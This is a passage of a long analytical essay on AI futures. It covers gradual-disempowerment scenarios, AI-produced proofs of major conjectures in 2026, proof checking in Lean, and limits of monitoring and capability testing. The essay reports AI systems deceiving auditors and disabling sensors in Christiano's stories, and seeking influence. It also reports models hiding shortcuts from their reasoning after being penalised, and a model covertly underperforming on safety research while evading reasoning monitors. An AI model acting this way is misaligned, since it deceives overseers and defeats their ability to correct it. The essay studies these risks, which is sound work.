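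The AI Futures Project's point about AI companies is stronger. As Davidson also argued, these companies can use their own models immediately and face little regulation, so most of the delays in the chain don't apply to them. The 2026 figures from Anthropic and OpenAI fit this well. Ordinary productivity growth elsewhere is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

The reply also challenges the example of self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken two decades because current AI needs so much data, and better AI might need less. This is plausible, but developers would still have to show regulators and passengers that the car is safe.

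### Can AI research check itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the tasks that are easiest to measure are usually the least like real professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but this was weak evidence that it could practise law. If AI research is similar, AI might keep improving its scores without getting much better at anything else.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and disagrees with the view of AI as normal technology. He concedes that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that AI research is unusually easy to measure. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters a new video game or how many open mathematical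 problems it solves. Improvements found this way also tend to work on other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it also worked for images.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty is in defining a good measure that a model can't game and producing the data to go with it. Patel agrees that data matters. A study he funded found that better data accounted for more of the progress in basic training between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data, and AI could learn to do both without experts from every other profession.

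This is a good answer for the early stages of training, but it is less convincing for knowledge that exists only inside a particular company, because filtering can't find what nobody has written down. Patel's video editor is also an awkward example for his own side, because models have become enormously better at everything his measures cover and the editor still has a job. His case depends on the next few years bringing as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and on that being enough to close such gaps.

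Narayanan also describes a problem he calls the production-progress paradox. Individual scientists have become more productive, while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. Productivity is obvious immediately, but people often recognise progress only years later, so a company could optimise for productivity instead. If its researchers all rely on similar models, their ideas may also become more alike. He thinks it is too early to know whether this will hold back AI companies.

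### The sceptics' forecasting record

The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks they have to acknowledge their forecasting record. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people who have proved good at prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, well below even Christiano's 8%. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

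Narayanan and Kapoor can account for much of this, because their forecast allows for sudden gains in methods and because people or programs can check answers in mathematics. It is harder to reconcile with their claim that AI will far surpass people in relatively few areas of real intellectual work, since research mathematics is a substantial area and now looks like one of them.

Williams accepts one general reason for doubt, which is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Few claims are more extraordinary than a prediction of the largest transformation in history within a few years. He argues that the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that the change will be slower and more uneven than its believers expect, not that AI will lead to a different outcome. He thinks none of them is strong enough to rule out the faster version.

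The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's article, goes further in his introduction. He is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without one. If he is right, a decade or more of gradual progress would still leave people supervising systems far more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would then have to work in conditions they were not designed for, because the two expect AI never to become meaningfully more capable than people using AI.

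## Gradual disempowerment: institutions become too complex for people to follow

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people to review AI's work before the next step begins. In the scenarios below, people give up these reviews one at a time, usually for a sensible reason. Life gets better for most of that time, but people end up with little say over how their society runs.

### Getting what people measure

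In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) notes that some goals are much easier to measure than others. An AI system can learn to persuade someone by trying thousands of messages and seeing which ones work. It can't use the same method to learn to help that person find out what is true, because no quick measurement shows whether it has succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue the others. He expects that institutions will have to give AI a measurable stand-in for what they want, and that the stand-in will diverge from what they want over time.

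Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report half of them. The city asks an AI system to bring the 500 reports down to 300. The system can do this by preventing 400 burglaries or by making reporting so tiresome that residents report only 30% of burglaries. An official who suspects the second method can survey residents, and the system then has to do well on the survey too. Christiano thinks repairs like this will work for a while. He expects the systems to eventually become too complicated for people to repair through their own reasoning, so AI will do the repairs, and it too will aim at something measurable.

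The first thing people lose is the ability to tell whether the figures they see still mean what they used to. Christiano expects much of the public to sense vaguely that things have gone wrong, while experts disagree in good faith because people really are getting richer. He doubts there would be any moment when everyone agreed that things had gone off course. A country that slowed down would also fall behind its rivals.

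The essay's second half describes a more violent failure. Some AI systems may come to seek influence for its own sake, and training wouldn't necessarily weed them out, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how common such systems would be. They would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. He thinks that failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

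### Judging by results

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) follows a society that copes with AI better than he expects ours to. He didn't write it as a forecast, and he made alignment (getting AI to do what people want) harder and the outcome worse than he expects.

At first, AI runs factories, designs robots and writes code, and the people in charge more or less understand what it is doing. Then its work becomes too complicated for them to say why one robot is better than another, or to judge an investment that depends on where the whole economy will be in six months. They go by results instead. The products sell, their savings grow, and their cities survive in war games, so for a long time the loss of understanding seems to do no harm.

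Judging AI by its results works as long as people find the mistakes. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an automated factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Developers respond by penalising any fraud discovered later and adding cameras, satellites and more auditors to check the existing ones. With each repair, AI gets better at making sure that nobody reports a problem. Having no reported problems is as good as having no problems only while the reports are reliable, and machines increasingly build the sensors that the reports depend on.

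People in Christiano's story do notice, and many are frightened. For a time, AI watchdogs explain which developments are dangerous, and people act on the warnings. But an AI whose job is to find alarming stories will always find some. If one warning in a thousand is real and investigators have time for fifty a year, they will come across a real one about every twenty years. In Christiano's story they wouldn't recognise it, because the more sceptical AI auditors always report a danger but can never demonstrate it in terms people understand, and so people stop listening. Finally, machines disable or deceive the sensors, so the reports stay perfect even though everyone is dead or powerless.

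The staff in *AI 2027* also had to supervise AI through other AI, but only inside one company. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives a reason to expect the problem to spread. People who want to use AI in a new field now often have to understand that field quite well. He expects AI to take over this work too, and if that happens, there may be fields that no person has ever learned.

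### Companies that trade with one another

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a main story about competition among many companies. Software firms sell an AI assistant that helps managers run their staff. It works so well that managers automate most of their own jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, can do business fastest with one another. They become a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

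In this scenario, people first lose the ability to keep up with companies. A company that closes one deal a minute closes 43,200 between monthly board meetings. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to their own digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the transactions. Board members worry, but can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. They also struggle to make a legal case, because American competition law mostly depends on whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers are getting excellent goods at very low prices. Eventually everyone can see that the companies' aims don't include human survival, but by then people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

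Critch tells several versions of the story, such as one where engineers automate their work before managers do and one where banks automate themselves and keep up. They all end the same way because competition rewards whoever removes the slow human step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if the person in front changes or someone wanders off for a while. If he is right, fixing one company's AI would not be enough, and people would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

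Competition explains why people in this story stop making the decisions, but it doesn't fully explain the ending. A company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could automate just as fully, trade just as quickly and make just as much money, and those shareholders would presumably want the air to stay breathable. The ending also requires AI whose aims differ from those of its owners, or owners who can't agree to protect what they share.

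### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system sets out to take it. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. This need limits how badly an institution can treat people, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

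If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer need people to do it. This also weakens deliberate forms of influence such as strikes and protests, which work partly by withholding something an institution needs.

An imaginary state raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on people's work. Its schools cost 10 units a year. Without them, workers would be less skilled, and revenue from taxes on work would fall by a quarter. AI then makes the country much richer but replaces most workers.

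| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's work | 80 | 20 |
| Other taxes, later mostly on AI companies | 20 | 380 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 400 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers strike for a year | 8% | 0.5% |
| Revenue that depends on the schools, which cost 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Share of revenue that the schools cost | 10% | 2.5% |

The state can now afford its schools four times as easily as before, but the schools no longer bring in enough revenue to cover their cost. A government that cares about children will still keep them open, but one that cares only about revenue, and would have kept them open before, will now close them.

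When people lose influence in one sphere, their influence in the others then weakens too. Most of the state's money comes from AI companies, so ministers have more reason to listen to the companies than to teachers. The companies can pay for AI that produces most of what voters read and watch. Voters who keep hearing that AI makes better decisions may accept a smaller role in politics, which would make it easier to change the tax rules in the companies' favour.

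In this example, foresight is the first of the four abilities that people lose. They can still read the budget and see that the schools are open, but they expect the state to go on treating them well because it always has, and they may not realise how much that depended on their work. They could miss the change for years. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have a shrinking share of wealth and influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. People could easily mistake relative disempowerment for prosperity because they would still be comfortable.

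The nearest real cases are rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as places where most citizens live in abject poverty because the state doesn't need their labour. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off by world standards. But they have little power to remove their rulers, which fits the argument better than poverty would. Norway also has large oil revenues and has remained democratic, perhaps because it was a democracy before it found the oil. This supports the proposal in *Token Taxes* to tax AI early, before governments lose the incentive to look after citizens. But a tax on AI also makes the state more dependent on AI companies, so it matters a great deal whether citizens have a legal right to the money.

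Disempowerment could begin while people still hold every job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, points out that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. A team may win if its work costs less, even if that work reflects human values less well.

### What a slow takeoff gives people time to do

Many people think a slow, continuous takeoff is the safest path because society can learn from weak AI before it faces strong AI. The first systems that commit fraud or deceive their operators will do limited damage. Developers can study what went wrong, courts can decide who is liable, and governments can write rules before the next generation arrives.

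Christiano accepts much of this. He thinks the failures in his 2019 essay would be worse in a fast takeoff. In 2021 he guessed that the world would take between 3 and 30 years to go from "kind of weird" to changing beyond recognition. He set his story near the three-year end, and thought it would be significantly less scary if takeoff were much slower, because people would have time to solve the problems. Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centric model, suggests leaving most of the work on this risk for later in his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He expects people to understand the risk much better once it begins and to have powerful AI to help them, whereas a sudden takeover or coup might leave no time to respond.

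This argument requires early failures to be visible and to teach people the right lesson. In the 2021 story, what people learn from each failure is mostly how to keep that kind of failure out of the reports. Christiano warned in 2019 that a society good at catching small failures might never have a medium-sized one, so the first failure to seriously alarm people could be one they can't recover from. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern about armed forces, where small losses of control might go undetected until people have given up authority.

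Waiting also makes it harder to reverse delegation to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as having both little influence and no realistic way to regain it. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they can't reverse the decision. They would have no other way to get the work done, the AI employees could stop them, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want the change.

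Thirty years is still better than three, but the extra time helps less here than it does against a sudden takeover, where people can use it to run more tests before switching on a dangerous system. A gradual loss of influence has no such moment to prepare for. People would have to choose which decisions to keep for themselves when keeping them looked like a waste of money. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened, but nobody yet knows where they are.

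The word "gradual" may mislead people, as "slow" does. One reader of a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, thought most people would take "gradual" to mean many decades, when the process could last from a few months to several years.

### Truthful advisers

Davidson doubts that people with truthful, superintelligent advisers would drift into disaster, because the advisers would tell presidents and company heads what was coming and help them agree on how to prevent it. He thinks only a few dozen people would need to agree. He expects ordinary citizens to be in much more danger than their leaders, so he regards gradual disempowerment mainly as a route to extreme concentration of power.

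Someone replying to Davidson asked why leaders so often choose bad advisers today. Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In this scenario, customers dislike being told that their choices will do harm, so companies stop selling AI that is truthful about such things, and eventually deceive themselves too. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment has been technically solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

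The disagreement is about whether people could know that an AI adviser was truthful. If a bank's AI refuses someone a loan, an adviser can explain the decision clearly, but the customer needs expertise or another AI to check the explanation. Davidson hopes that AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check, and that this honesty will carry over to everything else, but in Christiano's 2021 story it doesn't. Nobody has shown which outcome is more likely for systems far more capable than people, and the value of advisers depends almost entirely on the answer.

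Davidson also thinks that a situation where AI is slightly misaligned but not seeking power might not last. Millions of AIs could work on alignment for years while people slowly lost influence. He argues that they would either solve the problem or be sabotaging the work, which is the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. One critic replies that a solution could go unused if safer AI performed worse, because anyone who adopted it would lose to a rival who didn't.

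### Owners and kings

People would also still own capital. Davidson points out that if AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to these owners. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, and governments could tax anything above that. To protect people without capital, the state could give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that they wouldn't depend on the government's generosity every year.

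People who live entirely on investments would still depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Everyone with savings depends on it today too, but a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives only on investments can't. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) describes how specialists in one area often expect another area to solve the problem, since states can regulate the economy, culture can influence the state, and so on. He calls this a shell game because all these systems are coming to rely less on people at the same time, so each system that has to correct another comes under more strain.

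In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. In the thirteenth century, its predecessors collected customs for the king, who had a large say in how much they took and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he now has almost no say.

Another reader objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. This is a fair objection to the idea that control slips away without anyone noticing, but the example still shows that legal authority can outlast real control by centuries. Charles could also raise an army of people who took his side, whereas in *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order to automated forces, find that nothing happens, and then run into the same problem when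 they try to respond.

### Public opposition and institutions nobody understands

The least realistic part of these scenarios may be that people lose power without much resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens disempowerment but leaving out feedback that would slow it, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organising and fighting back. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the AI exists.

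He is probably right that there would be serious conflict, but it is less clear whether it would restore people's control. Christiano's 2019 essay includes popular movements for reform, which he expects to be poorly directed. In one version of Critch's story, governments can't shut down the production web without a civil war against the people who depend on it. Opposition would have the best chance early, while employers and armies still need the people who object.

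People arguably already live with institutions too complex to follow. No single person understands the whole banking system, or the supply chain behind a pencil, and most people manage. But the people inside these systems understand their own parts, and they can refuse to go along with something or tell a journalist. Narayanan values this kind of human bottleneck. A comment on Davidson's post adds that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, because they needed those people.

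Societies do, however, support many people who contribute nothing to the economy. A reader of Kulveit's follow-up essay asked why they do so if institutions look after only the people they need. Another reader answered that working people care about their parents and children and use their influence to help them. This doesn't explain who would do so once nobody worked. Leaders and owners would still have families and consciences, so continued support might depend on how many of them there were and whether they really controlled their own AI.

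*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough for people to correct them when they go wrong. If that is already untrue in some countries, protecting existing arrangements won't be enough there, because citizens would first have to gain the influence the proposals are meant to preserve.

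## How far people can follow AI work in 2026: proofs, reasoning records and tests

In Christiano's 2021 story, people stop understanding what AI does and judge it by its results instead. Mathematicians were in roughly this position by autumn 2026, though they could check results far better than anyone in the story. They also feel the loss of understanding more than most people would, because they have always wanted a proof to explain why a statement is true as well as confirm it.

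### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", or reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settled one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof.

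The agents took 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with the OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) estimates that one person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to get through as much.

OpenAI published a written proof and a version for the proof checker Lean. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *After Math* (2026) that mathematicians have received an answer but not yet a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can explain to one another and use on other problems. People used to get both together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first grasping the main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. The Clay Institute wanted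 a proof here because a proof "gives not only certitude, but also understanding".

An argument can also be intelligible but incomplete. De Toffoli and Duede recall the geometer William Thurston, who had great insight into three-dimensional shapes but whose proofs were so incomplete that critics thought such work could hold the subject back.

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution might make the problem less useful as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, so the answer itself would change little for them. Most of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it.

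So far, work on the problem has continued to produce new mathematics. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with a lot of help from AI, proved that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Their strategy follows one of the approaches mathematicians had expected to work. The result is encouraging, but both men already knew the subject well and had been working on it since before OpenAI's announcement.

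Explaining such work still seems to depend on people like Alpöge and Buckmaster, who spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form for a related result they released in September. Tao (2026) learned some of the main ideas from Buckmaster over the phone, and called this a refreshing change from communicating through AI.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A Lean user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program within Lean, called the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the whole proof and has no bug, the theorem follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

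A person still has to check that the code states the intended theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the code mistakenly defines a prime as any whole number above zero. Lean will accept a very short proof, because 4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5 and so on. That proof is valid under the mistaken definition, but it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

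Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests asking about any claimed formal proof. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one? Does the code run? Does it prove the theorem it is supposed to prove? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Computers can do most of this, but people have to compare the formal statement with the informal one. For that, they need to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually a tiny fraction of the code.

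A successful check also does not cover any text published alongside the code. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not match its written proof. The theorem is still true, but somebody who wants to know why will read the written proof, which Lean has not checked.

### A proof that specialists could work through

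The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a more favorable example of human understanding. It concerns whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer must.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares the quantum computer's probability of answering yes to the reading on a dial, with one on-off switch for each digit of the data. The influence of a switch is how much the reading changes when someone flips it, squared and then averaged over all settings. Suppose the reading is

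0.1 + 0.5*a* + 0.2*bc* + 0.1*d*

where each letter is 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off. Flipping *a* always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *b* changes the reading by 0.2 when *c* is on and not at all when *c* is off, so its influence is only 0.02. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if the switches act only in small groups and the reading varies a fair amount, at least one switch must have a fair amount of influence, however many switches there are.

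If so, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential digit, works out how the dial now depends on the unread digits, and repeats this until no influential digit is left. By then the dial hardly depends on the unread digits, so the ordinary computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes. A quantum computer therefore wouldn't be able to use exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one on most random data.

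Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, gave the conjecture to a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system later improved the result twice while working on related problems.

Four specialists at MIT and Stanford then worked through the proof. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), explains it in about 27 pages and four main steps, and connects each step with earlier research. It settles for weaker numbers than the original proof to make the main ideas clearer. The four were unusually well prepared, because they had proved a special case of the conjecture themselves in August. They also used Anthropic's public models to help them understand the proof, which another AI system had found.

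The AI found the proof in three days. The specialists probably needed weeks to understand it, judging by the dates: PSI told Aaronson about the proof several weeks before announcing it on 6 November, and the specialists' explanation is dated 7 November.

Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because Lean had accepted it and experts had gone through it, and he added that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. Scientists routinely trust one another's results this way. It works because somebody has understood the argument, even if most people who rely on it have not.

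### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis is a precise claim about how the prime numbers are spread out. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper. The code has about 17 million lines.

*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version of the proof runs to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge, who first said it was more than 250,000, later called that figure a joke. Someone who read twenty pages every working day would need twelve years to finish the 60,000.

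Checking the proof took about a day. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's wording. Two programs confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in it.

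Understanding the proof will take much longer. According to Torres, Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. Tao's first impression is that the proof draws on most of the power of modern number theory and geometry. He thinks it helps that there is at least a human author to ask. Alpöge suspects that most of the text is unnecessary, so its length may exaggerate the difficulty. Someone still has to find a good explanation, which could be far shorter than the proof.

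The table compares five proofs from the autumn. Lean accepted all of them. The Euler equations describe a fluid without internal friction.

| Proof | Announced | Version for people to read | How far people had understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | 8 September | Manuscript that does not match the Lean proof | Still unclear in mid-September |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | 6 November | Specialists' explanation of about 27 pages | Specialists understand it |
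| Euler with no outside force | 20 November | Complete, readable proof | Better than the other two proofs of that day |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force | 20 November | Rough paper | General strategy clear |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | None | First impressions of the methods |

People can't always check a proof written by a person, and AI can sometimes help them do it. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

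### Results arrive faster than people can study them

In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once, most of them from a single prompt. If each took four specialists three weeks to understand, the whole batch would take about 90 years of one person's work. Mathematics has enough people for that, but each result may have only a handful of suitable readers, and new results would keep coming while they started on October's.

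Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The next evening, OpenAI published a proof that settled how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers must grow with their size. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, remarks that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then five days old, already felt like last week's news. Earlier that month, he had wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest it all.

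Aaronson also had trouble predicting which problems AI would solve. He had never expected the result on multiplying tables to be much easier than settling P versus NP, which is still open. He was also surprised that his own conjecture was missing from the October batch, since he assumed OpenAI must have tried it. By November, mathematicians could be fairly sure that AI would keep solving famous problems, but even an expert as close to the subject as Aaronson could not say which would come next.

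### Reading the reasoning record

A proof is a finished product, but a model's reasoning record, the text it writes while working on a problem, can also show how it reached an answer and what it considered along the way.

These records are readable because a language model first learns from text written by people, so it starts out writing in ordinary language. They also contain part of the model's work on hard problems. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as people do when they multiply large numbers on paper. On an easy problem, the model may be able to work without writing anything, and the record may not show how it found the answer.

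Later training can make reasoning records less useful. Developers reward models for right answers, and this reward doesn't depend on whether people can understand the reasoning written before the answer. The wording can drift into abbreviations and odd phrases that work for the model, and rewarding shorter text makes this more likely. Developers could also let a model pass numbers to itself instead of words, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

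Grading a model's reasoning record is a more direct problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

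Anyone who read only the records would have thought the model was behaving much better. The same problem arose in the city where reports of burglary fell but burglaries did not. Google cites this problem as a reason it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy seems right, but it means developers who see bad reasoning have to leave the text alone and find another way to change the behaviour behind it.

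OpenAI reported a similar problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), which found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the work as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

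Reasoning records are still worth keeping. If a model writes that it plans to cheat, this is good evidence that it will, and staff can act on it. A clean record is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, especially if training has taught the model which thoughts lead to a penalty. Matched tasks like OpenAI's can reveal problems that people miss when reading the records, but somebody has to suspect a problem before designing the comparison.

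Honest records can also be too long to read. The 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run come to nearly 100 billion words, at roughly three quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute full-time would need more than 3,000 years to finish, so AI has to do most of the reading for work on this scale.

### When tasks outrun the people who time them

People who can't follow how an AI system works can still test what it can do. METR does this with its time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take people. The method needs tasks that AI sometimes fails and people who can be timed doing them, and both have become hard to find.

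According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in its original measurements took people eight hours or less. That month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advises against taking this number literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, the two ends of that interval are about 16 months of progress apart.

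The interval is so wide partly because the test had few long tasks. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of success at tasks that take a person 30 hours. If the test contains eight such tasks, the system will usually solve between two and six, for a measured success rate of 25% to 75%. With 80 tasks, the rate would usually fall between 40% and 60%.

More tasks would help, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Having three people do each of 80 thirty-hour tasks takes 7,200 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's working time. If the horizon doubles every four months, the tasks have to be eight times as long a year later, and timing them takes nearly 29 years of work. METR can hire more people, but one person would still need a year to finish a year-long task, and at that rate the AI's horizon would grow eightfold in the meantime.

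METR therefore has to estimate some of the times, and for some tasks no human attempt succeeded at all. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers mostly did the harder tasks, which can't be determined from the public data.

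Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means AI ability may not be increasing steadily even when time horizons double at a steady rate.

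Forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too conservative.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some AI abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

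These results support the view that AI is less capable where nobody can grade the work automatically. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised by them. But to test the models' judgement, METR's own researchers had to read each proposal and decide whether it was any good. This works only as long as the researchers are better judges than the models. If a model proposes a test that is useful for reasons they don't see, they may give it the same low mark.

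People also have less time to check AI work. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates, each new set of tests will be out of date in half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because METR has limited capacity, it may measure some models long after their release and others not at all.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

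People can still learn from a system that is better than they are. The clearest evidence comes from chess, where computers have beaten the best players for decades. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found ideas inside DeepMind's AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

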